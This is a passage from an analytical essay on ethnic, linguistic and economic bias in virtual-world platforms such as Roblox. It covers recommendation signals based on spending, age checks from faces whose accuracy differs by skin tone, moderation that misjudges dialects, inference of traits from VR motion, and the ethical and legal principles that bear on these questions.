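Averages also conceal how many people spend. If ten of a world's 1,000 players spend 5,000 Robux each, the average is 50 Robux per player. If 400 players in another world of the same size spend 50 each, the average is 20. The first world ranks higher on Robux spent. But if each buyer spent on only one day, the second ranks higher on spend days, with an average of 0.4 per player against 0.01. Counting days therefore reduces the advantage of a few rich customers, though it doesn't help players who can't pay at all.

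Removing spending from the score could hurt some small communities. The builder of Empire Clash, a complex historical game, wrote in a reply to Ciancutti that most newcomers leave early but those who like it stay for a long time and spend a lot. High spending used to make up for the early exits. The builder reported that home recommendations had fallen by almost half since late February and blamed the new algorithm. Roblox dates the first deployment to April, so the timing is doubtful, but the mechanism is plausible. It would apply equally to a world in a minority language whose few visitors were willing to pay.

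Money also affects which worlds get built and can be recommended. Since June, Roblox has paid builders of eligible games a 42% higher rate on spending by American adults, a change it announced in April (Roblox, 2026). American adults already bring in over 50% more per user than younger Americans, according to the shareholder letter. An average adult is therefore worth at least 1.5 × 1.42, or about 2.1 times as much as a younger American to the builder of an eligible game. North America accounts for over half of all spending on Roblox (PocketGamer.biz puts it at $846 million in the second quarter). A builder who needs the income has good reason to design for American adults rather than for Elif's neighbours.

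### Weak phones and early exits

If a system records only how long a player stayed, it cannot distinguish a crash in the first minute from a player leaving out of boredom. Roblox's definition of the bounce rate does not exclude crashes, and builders noticed this on the day of the June announcement. One asked about players whose devices have 1.5 GB of memory and crash within minutes. Another complained that the home page kept sending such players and asked for a way to limit access for underperforming devices, because "this would solve the bounce rate".

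These posts show that builders have an incentive to exclude people with cheap phones, but not that any builder has done so or how common the crashes are.

Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose 20% of new players leave a game early when it runs properly, and the game crashes immediately on half of all weak devices. The early-exit rate among people with weak devices is then 60%, made up of the 50% whose game crashes and 20% of the rest. A game with weak devices in 10% of its audience would have an overall rate of 24%, while one with 40% would have a rate of 36%. The second game is just as enjoyable but looks much worse, and its builder could bring the rate back to 20% by shutting out the weak devices.

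The same builder could also make the game light enough to run on Elif's old phone. This would lower the bounce rate, improving the game's score on the signal, and gain an audience. But it takes more work than blocking old phones, and a builder whose income comes from players with good devices may not think it worthwhile. An auditor could ask Roblox to report early exits by device, with crashes counted separately. If crashes account for most of the difference between devices, the signal mainly reflects players' hardware.

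### What Fortnite does differently

Fortnite, the shooting game from Epic Games, also hosts worlds built by users, called islands, and recommends them on a page called Discover. Epic Games lists playtime, bounce rate, retention and social play among its most important metrics, much as Roblox does. The list is only partial, but it does not include spending. Meta's description of notifications that recommend Horizon Worlds also focuses on behaviour, such as visits, time spent and high-fives with other users (Meta).

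Fortnite counts how many people are playing an island at one moment and how many have played it in the past week, and both totals depend on the size of the island's audience. Roblox uses averages per user so that small games with devoted players aren't at a disadvantage. In Fortnite, an island in Welsh could satisfy its visitors more than an average English one and still have lower totals. Fortnite also often treats leaving within five minutes as an early exit, so a crash after four minutes could count against an island there but wouldn't under Roblox's three-minute limit.

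### How small communities lose exposure

A recommender learns from what people do with the things it shows them. If it shows a world to few people, it learns little about that world and is less likely to show it again. This feedback loop usually produces popularity bias, in which already popular items get more exposure than people's tastes alone would justify. Roblox describes its process as "explore and expand". The system shows a game to some users and, if they respond well, recommends it to more users like them.

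Chance is more likely to distort the result of a small trial. Suppose 30% of visitors to a world would return, and the system stops showing any world where fewer than 25% of test visitors do. With 50 test visitors, the world would fail by chance about 22% of the time, but with 5,000 it would almost never fail. Once the system stops showing the world, it collects no new data that could correct the mistake.

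The trial can also reach the wrong people. Suppose an ordinary world has a return rate of 20%, and the system, which knows little about Kurdish speakers, shows a Kurdish-language world to 100 users, of whom only five understand the language. Three of those five return, along with four of the others. The measured rate is only 7%, though 60% of the intended audience came back. Using averages per user doesn't help here, because most of the users counted don't understand Kurdish.

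New worlds on Roblox face this problem. Several builders asked how a game could earn good figures from Recommended for You before the feature had sent it any players. Roblox says that even a small number of players can qualify a game for wider testing. Fortnite tests each new island for up to two weeks, but a fixed period still yields less information about an island that appeals to fewer people.

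Children may have fewer worlds to choose from before any ranking begins. In mid-2026, Roblox's accounts for younger users offered about 30,000 of the platform's millions of games. According to one builder who replied to Ciancutti, a game must attract more than 500 age-checked spenders aged 16 or over within 60 days before it can reach all ages. If the builder is right, a world made for children in a small or poor community could fail to qualify because too few people that age had spent money in it.

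Evidence from other platforms suggests that such loops can make local culture less visible. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops in Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used listening data from the music site Last.fm to simulate users who kept accepting recommendations. Most of the algorithms tested came to recommend less music from the listener's own country, and listeners in countries with little data, such as Finland, lost the most in the long run. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar simulation with film ratings, in which the loop generally affected women, the minority in the data, more than men. Both results come from simulations, and people in virtual worlds also follow their friends, which could weaken the loop or keep a community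 seeing mostly its own content.

On Roblox, by contrast, playing time has become less concentrated in the biggest games. The top ten accounted for about 20% of playing time in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30% three years earlier. The fall wasn't steady. Over the last year, total playing time grew 5% and time outside the top ten grew 25%, which implies that the top ten had about a third of the total in mid-2025. Their share seems to rise and fall with big hits. Dubit, a company that analyses the platform, found that the median game in the top 20 had been there for 14 months in July 2024 and for seven in December 2025. Popular games evidently don't keep their place forever, but when one English-language hit replaces another, Kurdish-language worlds may not gain any visitors.

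### Regional and personalised prices

Regional prices let people in poorer regions buy more, but they may also lower a world's rank. Suppose a pass costs 100 Robux by default and 60 in a poorer region. The same number of sales there brings in 40% fewer Robux, so the world needs about 67% more buyers to earn the same amount. Roblox doesn't mention any adjustment for regional prices in its description of the spending signal. Spend days avoid the problem because a cheap purchase counts as much as an expensive one.

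Prices based on location can differ by ethnicity if the areas are small enough. Angwin, Mattu and Larson (2015) showed this outside virtual worlds in *The Tiger Mom Tax*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. The Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged different prices for the same online course depending on the customer's postcode. Asian Americans were almost twice as likely as other people to be offered a higher price. Income didn't fully explain this, since the pattern also held in some poorer Asian neighbourhoods. The company said it set prices according to the cost of doing business and the competition in each area. How Roblox draws its pricing regions therefore matters, because a player's country is a much weaker indicator of ethnicity than their city district.

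Automated price tests raise a different problem, because the price that earns the most can be too high for poorer players. Suppose 100 players want a pass, and the richer ones would pay up to 100 Robux and the poorer ones up to 40. A price of 40 brings in 4,000 Robux because everyone buys. If 30 players are rich, a price of 100 brings in only 3,000, so the test selects the lower price. If 50 are rich, the higher price brings in 5,000, so the test selects it and the other 50 players go without. This can happen even if the test assigns prices entirely at random.

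Charging each person a different price could help the poorer players in that example. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) tested personalised prices at ZipRecruiter, a job site whose customers are businesses. Personalised prices raised the company's expected profit by 19% compared with the most profitable uniform price. Customers were worse off overall, but over 60% of them benefited. The results may differ for children's purchases in a game, because the software might classify a child who begs for a hat every day as someone willing to pay a lot.

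Buyers can create unequal prices without an algorithm. CryptoPunks are 10,000 small digital portraits that people trade and often use as profile pictures. Nguyen (2022), in *Racial discrimination in non-fungible token (NFT) prices?*, found that portraits with darker skin sold for less than those with lighter skin. Scarcity can't easily explain this, because the collection has 2,824 portraits with the darkest skin tone and 3,006 with the tone labelled light. The most likely causes are buyers' own preferences and their guesses about what later buyers will pay.

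These prices are a market outcome and don't prove that any recommender was biased, but they matter to an auditor because a recommender could learn from them. If a shop ranked avatar items by revenue, and buyers paid less for dark-skinned figures, the shop would show those figures less often. A Black player looking for a dark-skinned avatar would have to scroll further to find one, and the resulting lower sales would seem to justify the ranking. Whether this happens in any virtual world's shop is unknown.

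### Characters run by language models

Builders can now use language models to run shopkeepers, guides and opponents that talk freely with players. Traditional characters give everyone the same lines, but these characters may respond differently depending on a player's name, spelling or dialect, any of which can indicate ethnicity or class.

*FairGamer* (2025) tested language models in game settings, including as characters, opponents and scene designers. The models' social biases affected their decisions strongly enough to upset the balance of play. xAI's Grok-3 had the worst average result. The models showed similar biases towards real and invented groups, so a builder can't avoid the problem just by populating a world with invented ones.

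Players reveal their background through how they write, even if they never mention it. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences in seven German dialects and the same sentences in standard German. Every model linked the dialect writers with more negative traits and showed bias in decisions about them. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias. A game character that decides whom to trust with a quest makes a similar judgement, although the tests didn't involve games.

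OpenAI found much smaller effects for names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different names and found no overall difference in quality. Fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. But requests for stories were among the tasks most prone to stereotypes, and much of what a game character does is close to storytelling.

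All of these tests used models that have since been replaced, and a character's instructions can greatly change its behaviour, so an auditor has to test the character itself. How much harm it can do depends largely on what the builder lets it decide. If ordinary code sets the prices, a biased shopkeeper can be cold to Elif because of her misspelt German, but it can't charge her more. If the model can haggle, it can do both, and she couldn't know what the next customer paid because each conversation is private.

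## Finding where faces, voices and movements are misread or reveal traits

Platforms also base decisions on players' faces, voices and movements, which can cause two problems. A system may be less accurate for some groups, for instance if an age check mistakes dark-skinned 14-year-olds for 17-year-olds more often than it does other 14-year-olds. A system may also infer traits that players never disclosed, such as ethnicity, and these traits may then influence what players see or whom they meet. Fixing the first problem can worsen the second, because a company usually needs data on ethnicity to find out which groups its system misjudges.

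### Roblox's face check and who may talk to whom

Roblox players must complete an age check to chat, and software usually estimates their age from a selfie. Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation* lists six age bands: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20 and 21 or over. Roblox's *A New Era of Safety*, which announced the worldwide rollout, states that players can by default chat with their own band and the adjacent ones. A 14-year-old can therefore chat with anyone from 9 to 17, and a 17-year-old with anyone from 13 to 20. Children under 9 need a parent's consent to chat, and players aged 13 or over can chat more freely with people they know.

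According to Biometric Update's *Roblox rolls out facial age estimation for chat access globally*, players can chat with their own age band and every band below it. This differs from Roblox's own description and would let a 30-year-old write to a nine-year-old, although Roblox designed the system to keep under-16s from chatting with adults. An auditor should use Roblox's version.

The estimates come from Persona, a company that checks identities online using a model built by Paravision, as Paravision's *White Paper* explains. A wrong estimate can now affect which games a player can open as well as their access to chat, because Roblox introduced age-based accounts in June 2026 (Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*).

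### What an average error of 1.4 years means for one player

Roblox says the system's age estimates for people under 18 are too high or too low by 1.4 years on average (the mean absolute error). The figure comes from a British certification test with about 2,000 participants. Persona also publishes results from two other tests, in which the error for ages 13 to 17 was 1.77 and 1.84 years. The British test may include younger children, whose ages the software estimates more accurately, which would partly explain its lower figure.

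Suppose Elif is 14 and a half, in the middle of the 13–15 band, and the errors follow a normal distribution and are as likely to be too high as too low. The standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, or 1.75 years. Each edge of her band is 1.5 years away, or about 0.85 standard deviations. About 39% of errors would be larger than that, so the check would put her in the wrong band about 39% of the time. If the mean error for people who look like her were 2.1 years, this would rise to about 57%.

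| Band assigned to Elif | Chance at a mean error of 1.4 years | Chance at 2.1 years | Whom she could chat with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Below 1% | 2% | Up to 12, with a parent's consent |
| 9–12 | 20% | 27% | Up to 15 |
| 13–15 (correct) | 61% | 43% | 9 to 17 |
| 16–17 | 17% | 19% | 13 to 20 |
| 18 or over | 2% | 9% | 16 or over; 18 or over if placed in the top band |

The mean error is only 50% larger in the third column, but Elif is four times as likely to be placed among adults. Large errors become common much faster than the average error grows, so an auditor who compares only average errors between groups will underestimate the difference in serious errors.

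Narrower age bands also make errors more likely. The 16–17 band covers only two years, so even an estimator with a mean error of 1.4 years would put a player who has just turned 17 in the wrong band about 57% of the time.

If the check is wrong by one age band, Elif can still chat with others her own age. But if it puts her in 16–17, she and people aged 18 to 20 can also message each other. If it puts her in 18–20, she can no longer chat with any of her classmates, but she can chat with adults of any age.

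The mistake also affects which server Elif joins, through the Text Chat signal in matchmaking. Suppose one server is full of players aged 13 to 15 and another is full of players aged 18 to 20, all in their correct bands. If Elif is in her correct band too, the first server gets all three Text Chat points and the second gets none. If the check has put her in 16–17, both servers get three points, so the signal no longer steers her away from adults. If it has put her in 18–20, the adult server leads by three points, more than the Language signal could offset.

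Players can appeal by showing an identity document, or a parent can correct the age through parental controls. This helps only families who notice the mistake, have the papers and want it changed. A 14-year-old placed with 17-year-olds may be happy about the mistake and not report it.

### Results by skin tone and origin

Persona took part in an Australian trial that tested many age-check systems in 2025, and its results were less clear-cut than those in the worked example. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) covers laboratory tests on 226 images of 14-year-olds. The software estimated 12% of them to be under 13 and 44% to be 16 or over, so it would have put 56% in the wrong Roblox age band. It overestimated ages more often than it underestimated them, and overestimates are riskier for a child. The trial used the raw estimates without a safety margin.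 Roblox may add a margin or use a newer model, so its error rate could be lower.

The trial also compared skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very pale to very dark. The mean error was 1.39 years for the two lightest types, 1.52 for the middle two and 1.95 for the two darkest. Among under-16s, the software judged 22% of the lightest group and 42.5% of the darkest to be 16 or over. The trial did not publish counts, but its percentages together imply 88 of 397 children in the lightest group and 34 of 80 in the darkest.

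A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It could partly reflect age differences between the skin-type groups, because the software passed 61% of 15-year-olds as 16 or over but only 15% of 13-year-olds. The trial doesn't give ages within each group, but the published rates imply that about 73% of the under-16s in the darkest group were at least 13, compared with 66% in the lightest. That difference is too small to explain the gap, although the darkest group could have contained more 15-year-olds.

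In the trial, the software mistook adults with dark skin for minors less often than it did other adults. The rate was 10%, compared with 28% for adults with the lightest skin. Both results would follow if the software tends to overestimate the age of people with dark skin. The trial's conclusion was that performance was less consistent for this group but that this did not amount to bias against it. That seems too generous for a system that controls which strangers a child can talk to, because greater convenience for adults doesn't make up for exposing children to older people.

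The trial may have missed some of the problem because it used software to sort faces by skin type and left out images that the software couldn't classify reliably because of the lighting. These may have included some of the hardest images. In a separate manual test, the system misjudged a Torres Strait Islander user at the 13+ threshold by three to four years. Persona reports that it estimated one Indigenous 15-year-old to be 62, and treats this as an outlier that distorted the average for that age.

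Persona's own figures by race, based on about 200,000 images supplied by a partner, show smaller differences. For girls aged 13 to 17, the mean error ranged from 1.59 years for white girls to 1.89 for East Asian girls, with Black girls at 1.74. White boys also had the lowest error in that age range. But among girls aged 6 to 12, white girls had the highest error, so the software isn't most accurate for the same group at every age.

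These categories would be of little use to Elif. Persona follows US census conventions, which have traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white. If the software did badly on Turkish or Kurdish faces, the average for everyone classed as white would hide it.

### What the American tests add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing public test of age-estimation software. It uses government photographs, including those from immigration applications, and treats country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. For people aged 14 to 30, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reported mean errors from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa.

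Developers have since submitted better software, but the lowest mean errors in the February 2026 update were still 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for West African men, both achieved by a program from the company ROC (Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). By May, the differences between groups were shrinking among the newest programs (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

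Errors in age estimates have usually been larger for women than for men. When NIST published its first results in 2024, it said the reasons were unknown. In Persona's figures for teenagers, the mean error is smaller for girls (1.72 years) than for boys (1.81 years), so an auditor can't assume that a general finding holds for a particular product.

Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of age estimation programs changes with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold. A platform that buys the program with the best overall score may therefore get one that works poorly for some of its users. Errors could also depend on income, because cheaper or older phones may take lower-resolution pictures. If Elif's old phone takes blurred selfies, the check may misjudge her age.

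No NIST result seems to cover the software that Roblox uses. Persona names NIST among the organisations that have evaluated its age checks, but neither Persona nor Paravision is among the participants in the August 2025 edition of NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), and coverage of the February and May 2026 updates names neither as a new entrant. Persona may be referring to NIST's tests of face recognition, which is a different task. Paravision's *Proven accuracy across the product suite* lists NIST results for face recognition and British certification for age estimation. NIST's figures therefore show that large group differences are common in this technology, but they do not measure the differences on Roblox.

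### Estimating age from behaviour

In August 2026, Roblox described a system that supplements its face check by testing whether an account's behaviour still fits its recorded age, since someone might pass the face check and then hand the account to a younger sibling. According to Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie*, the system uses data on whom players connect with and how often, what they play and when, how they use their accounts, and how they write. Separate models turn each kind of data into probabilities for the age bands, and a final model combines them.

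Language and social life vary between communities as well as between ages, as Roblox acknowledges. An adult who is learning German, writes short, simple sentences and plays mostly with younger cousins might seem to be a child. Roblox had earlier announced that it would ask players to repeat the age check if they seemed significantly older or younger than expected. If the behavioural system misjudges language learners more often, they will have to repeat the face check more often. For those with dark skin, that check may also be less accurate.

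Roblox trains the models on nearly 30 million accounts for which it knows the player's age with high confidence, mostly because the player completed a stronger check. These players aren't typical, so Roblox gives more weight to underrepresented groups. If Turkish speakers made up 10% of the training accounts but 20% of all players, each of their accounts would count double.

Reweighting can't make up for people who are missing from the data altogether. If recently arrived refugees avoid the check, doubling the weight of settled Turkish speakers only makes the models fit that group more closely. Roblox bases its targets on surveys and adjusts for several characteristics at once, but doesn't say which characteristics. If language isn't one of them, the correction may leave differences between language groups untouched.

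Roblox reports three measures of accuracy, each of which leaves much open:

- The combined model has a mean average precision above 0.9. This score, which can't exceed 1, measures how well the model ranks accounts that belong in a band above those that don't. It isn't the share of players in the right band.
- More than 99% of high-confidence estimates stay in the same broad band from one day to the next. But a model that misjudges someone's German today will probably misjudge it tomorrow.
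- When the model is highly confident, it agrees with trained human reviewers about adults more than 80% of the time. Roblox gives no such figure for children.

Roblox's account contains no results by ethnicity or language. The company does monitor the outcomes when players repeat the age check, and an auditor could ask for these by language setting. If repeat checks confirmed the original age far more often for players with the language set to Turkish than for those with it set to German, the behavioural system would be raising more false alarms about the Turkish group.

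### Speech and writing that software misjudges

One way to moderate voice chat is to turn speech into text and scan the text for abuse, so transcription errors carry over into the scan. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems got about 35 words in every 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the cause was pronunciation rather than choice of words.

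Text filters can treat a dialect itself as offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the human labels. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect.

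Companies have replaced the systems that both studies tested, and neither study involved a virtual world, so the numbers can't be carried over to Roblox or VRChat in 2026. An auditor could still reuse the designs, for example by having speakers of several dialects read the same harmless sentences in voice chat and counting how many the platform blocks.

As with the age bands, a small difference in error rates becomes a much larger difference in consequences if penalties add up. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard German and 2% of those in a dialect, and three blocks in one evening bring a suspension. Someone who writes 100 harmless messages that evening has about an 8% chance of suspension if they write in standard German and about a 32% chance if they write in the dialect.

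Moderation can also fail by missing abuse. If a filter works well in German but poorly in Kurdish, Kurdish players may have fewer messages blocked but get less protection from insults in Kurdish. Comparing only block rates would make them look better off.

### Filters and avatar generators that change ethnic features

Beauty filters alter faces on camera, and avatar generators turn a photo or description into a figure. If such a tool lightens skin or narrows noses by default, players from some groups must undo those changes to look like themselves.

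Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, compared faces before and after applying eight popular Instagram filters. They ran two programs that classify faces by race on 5,000 faces from each of seven racial groups. After filtering, both programs gave higher average scores for "White" in every group. With one program, the score rose from 27.7 to 35.4 out of 100 for Middle Eastern faces and from 4.4 to 7.2 for Black faces. With the other, it rose by less than one point for Southeast Asian faces.

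The direction is consistent, but it's less clear what the programs were detecting. White faces also received higher "White" scores after filtering, so the programs may have responded partly to smoother or brighter skin. One program already misclassified many people as white in the original photos. Riccio and Oliver call the results preliminary. They used small images, about 300 pixels, and expect stronger effects at higher resolution.

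In *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me—without my consent* (2022), Heikkilä, a journalist with Asian heritage, reported that 16 of the 100 avatars Lensa made from her selfies were topless, and many resembled generic Asian women from animation or games. A white colleague received far fewer sexualised images. A few people's results can't establish a rate, and Lensa made profile pictures rather than bodies for a virtual world. An auditor could make the comparison more rigorously by giving a platform's avatar generator matched photos from several groups and measuring how skin tone, facial features and clothing change.

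### What movement reveals

A virtual reality headset records the position and angle of the player's head and hands dozens of times a second. The platform has to send much of this data to other players' devices so that the avatar moves as the player does. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users from Head and Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023) tested what else the data reveals.

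Researchers surveyed 1,006 players of Beat Saber, a game in which people cut flying blocks in time to music, and collected publicly available recordings of their play. For each of 50 attributes, from height to political views, they divided players into two groups and trained a model to tell the groups apart. The model used only the first 1,024 frames of each recording, about 7 to 17 seconds at the usual recording rates, and the researchers averaged its predictions over up to 100 recordings per player. They tested it on equal numbers from both groups, so random guessing would be right half the time. The model did significantly better than chance on 41 of the 50 attributes.

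| Attribute | Correct from one recording | Correct per player | Players tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 60.3% | 81.7% | 60 |
| Ethnicity | 59.7% | 70.0% | 60 |
| Income | 55.0% | 68.8% | 80 |
| Languages | 56.5% | 65.0% | 80 |

The test groups were small. With 60 players, a measured accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true value from about 58% to 82%. Attributes with weaker results also tended to have more rounds of testing. If the researchers decided on extra rounds after seeing early results, the findings for income and languages are less certain than they look.

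The model may not have detected ethnicity or income from movement itself. Nair and colleagues note that some results may come from hidden correlations, for instance with age. The model could also identify people's controllers with 85% accuracy, and equipment costs money and varies between countries. Players also choose their own songs, each of which requires different movements, so the model might partly have picked up national differences in musical taste. These explanations matter for science, but a player's origin is still exposed if a system infers it from her controller.

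An accuracy of 70% is too low to identify members of a small minority reliably. If 100 of 1,000 players belong to the minority and the model is right 70% of the time for both groups, it flags 70 minority players and 270 others, so only about 21% of those it flags are in the minority. That is still about twice the minority's share of all players, which makes motion a proxy for belonging to the minority.

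The results come from experienced players of a single game, more than 80% of them men. They don't apply to people on phones, such as Elif and most visitors to the mobile version of Horizon Worlds, because phones don't send this kind of head and hand data. They are more relevant to VRChat users with headsets. These users may be identifiable even after switching to a new account, since an earlier study cited by Nair and colleagues identified more than 55,000 Beat Saber players from their movements with 94% accuracy.

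### When a hidden trait can influence a decision

A trait that a platform could infer from motion can affect how it treats users only if the platform feeds motion, or something computed from it, into a system that makes decisions. Roblox doesn't list motion among its signals for matchmaking or the home page, and Nair and colleagues did not examine whether any company uses it to sort people.

Suppose a recommender receives motion data and learns that people who move in a certain way tend to leave expensive worlds early. If that way of moving is more common in one ethnic group, the recommender will show that group fewer of those worlds.

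Roblox's behavioural age system reuses data from its recommendation team. The team computes a compact numerical summary of each player's behaviour to predict what the player will do next, and Roblox found that it could train models to predict age bands from the same summaries. If the summaries contain enough information to estimate age, they may well contain enough to estimate language or country, and perhaps income, though Roblox has published no such test. The company reviews the age system's inputs for privacy, but reviewing inputs one at a time could miss what they reveal together.

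## Deciding what the system owes its users: ethical principles and law

Suppose an auditor finds that Elif mostly meets other Turkish speakers, plays on slower servers and rarely sees the worlds that richer players see. Whether the platform has wronged her or broken the law depends on what it owes its users, and philosophers, standards bodies and lawmakers disagree about that.

### Four competing principles

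A platform might owe its users equal treatment, meaning the system applies one rule to everybody and ignores traits such as ethnicity. It might instead owe them equal quality of service, meaning the system works about equally well for every group, which may require treating groups differently. It might owe them an equal chance to be seen and met, so that no group ends up unseen or isolated. Or it might owe them respect for their choice of company, even when they choose for bad reasons.

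| Principle | Matching by language | A user's wish to avoid an ethnic group | Ranking worlds by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Acceptable if one formula covers all languages, unless the system must ignore language altogether | Unacceptable | Acceptable, since one formula covers all worlds |
| Equal quality of service | Desirable where players need to talk, but extra delay for small languages counts against it | Unacceptable if the avoided group gets fewer or worse servers | Doubtful if poorer players get less suitable worlds |
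| Equal chance to be seen and met | Doubtful, because it keeps groups apart | Unacceptable | Doubtful, because worlds popular with poorer players lose visitors |
| Choice of company | Desirable if players can switch it off | Acceptable in private settings | Irrelevant, since no user asked for it |

The principles are most evenly divided on language matching. It helps speakers of rare languages find someone to talk to, but makes them less likely to meet speakers of the majority language. An on/off setting would let each player decide, but a child who never opens the settings menu would get the company's default.

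### What makes discrimination wrong

Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning, whatever the person doing it intended. It insults nobody to place Elif with people she can talk to, but a menu option to avoid Turks would demean her even if few people used it. The theory is less helpful with hidden algorithms, because if a score sends Turkish players to worse servers and nobody notices, it is hard to say what social meaning the score has.

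Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, a view that easily covers the hidden score. But any ranking leaves someone worse off than they would be under another, so an auditor who takes this view must first choose a baseline for measuring harm, such as random placement or the service that a player with the German setting gets.

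Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices they have made in their own lives. A recommender would fail this test if it had months of data on what Elif plays but still predicted her taste from what other players with the Turkish setting like. On her first day, when the system has no other data about her, a guess based on her group is easier to excuse.

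Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), holds that discrimination can wrong people in several ways, one of which is to deny them a basic good, something they need in order to take part in society as equals. A hat for an avatar is not a basic good, but if a 14-year-old's classmates meet on Roblox every evening, being able to join and talk to them may come close. Discrimination in matchmaking and chat would then be more serious than discrimination in the shop, even though users spend their money in the shop.

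### When users want to avoid an ethnic group

Hutson, Taft and colleagues found in *Debiasing Desire* (2018) that most of the 25 highest-earning dating apps in the United States let users filter others by ethnicity. They argue that platforms shouldn't treat users' ethnic preferences as fixed, because design helps to form them. One of their examples is a Japanese app that sorts users into types of fictional monster, which gives people something other than ethnicity to notice first.

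Some evidence suggests that preferences do shift. In *The limits of racial prejudice* (2013), Kevin Lewis studied messages among more than 100,000 users of the American site OkCupid. People mostly wrote first to members of their own racial group, but crossed racial lines more readily when replying. Those who had replied to someone from another group then started more interracial conversations, at least for a short time. People may therefore have avoided other groups at first partly because they expected rejection. A system that learned only from first messages would treat that expectation as a firm preference and show people fewer members of other groups.

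Some systems infer an ethnic preference even when users state none. In 2016, users of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel who had stated no ethnic preference complained that it mostly showed them people of their own ethnicity. The company replied that such users still tended to prefer their own group. That may have been true on average, but the app overrode what each user had said.

The best argument for ethnic filters is that they help members of minorities find one another. When Grindr removed its ethnicity filter in 2020, other dating companies kept theirs partly for this reason. A Kurdish player looking for other Kurds has a different aim from someone avoiding Kurds, even if both use the same filter. Virtual worlds can help the first player without a filter, through groups and worlds that people join openly.

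American law gives people wide freedom to choose whom they live with. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a website that matched roommates by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. It held that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate. To decide whether a relationship is intimate enough for constitutional protection, the court looked at the group's size, its purpose, how selective its members are and whether they exclude others from critical aspects of the relationship. Two roommates easily qualify, but twenty strangers on a Roblox server don't seem to, since software put them there and any of them can leave within minutes. A private server for a few friends comes much closer to qualifying.

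The harm a preference does also depends on group size. Suppose 10% of players asked never to share a server with Turks, and the system kept Elif off any server where one of those players was present. On a dating site, she would lose 10% of possible partners. On a server with 19 other players drawn at random, the chance that none of them had made the request is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, so she would be shut out of about 86% of servers. Even if only 2% of players had made the request, she would be shut out of about a third.

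The platform could instead move the people who want to avoid Turkish users, leaving Elif free to join any server. But it would still have to label her as Turkish to know whom they wanted to avoid. In a public world, it is better to let users block individuals, with or without a reason, but not ethnic groups, because blocking an individual requires no ethnic label and doesn't affect the rest of the group.

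### Whether spending may buy attention

There is a case for ranking worlds by how much people spend in them. Purchases fund a service that most people use for free, and a platform that ignored revenue might not survive. Such a ranking would probably pass Hellman's test.

Poorer players, however, can do nothing to improve their position. The platform can also earn money without changing what it presents as a recommendation, for example by selling items and clearly marked advertisements. An acceptable compromise might use spending only to choose between worlds that players enjoy about equally, and guarantee a minimum quality of service for those who never pay.

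That minimum also seems the right starting point for matchmaking. Every group should get a playable connection and, in games that need conversation, someone they can talk to. Beyond that, players can reasonably choose whom to play with by language. Equal exposure matters more on a public home page than on a server, because a builder's livelihood can depend on the page, while no player has a right to be matched with particular strangers.

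### What published standards demand

Several bodies have written ethical standards that apply to virtual worlds. Most of these bodies agree that systems should not discriminate, but they differ more on how much companies should do. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021 with the support of 193 member states. Its list of protected traits includes language, religion, ethnic origin and economic or social condition of birth, so it covers nearly all of Elif's disadvantages.

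*The metaverse and its impact on human rights, the rule of law* (2024) warns that a few dominant languages could crowd out others, and that biased data could disadvantage minorities throughout virtual environments. The report comes from the Council of Europe, the 46-country body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Standards Association of IEEE, an engineers' organisation that writes technical standards. Nearly 50 experts contributed to it, and its views don't necessarily reflect either body's official policy.

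France's national committee on digital ethics, CNPEN, made a more practical proposal in its Opinion 9, *Metaverses* (2024). Users should be able to choose between a world that looks the same to everyone who picks that option, one adapted to interests they have stated, and one adapted using their data. Elif could then compare the versions herself. CNPEN also asks for the widest possible access regardless of financial means, but its proposal on settings is about what people see. The system could still use language to assign a server to a player who chose the uniform version.

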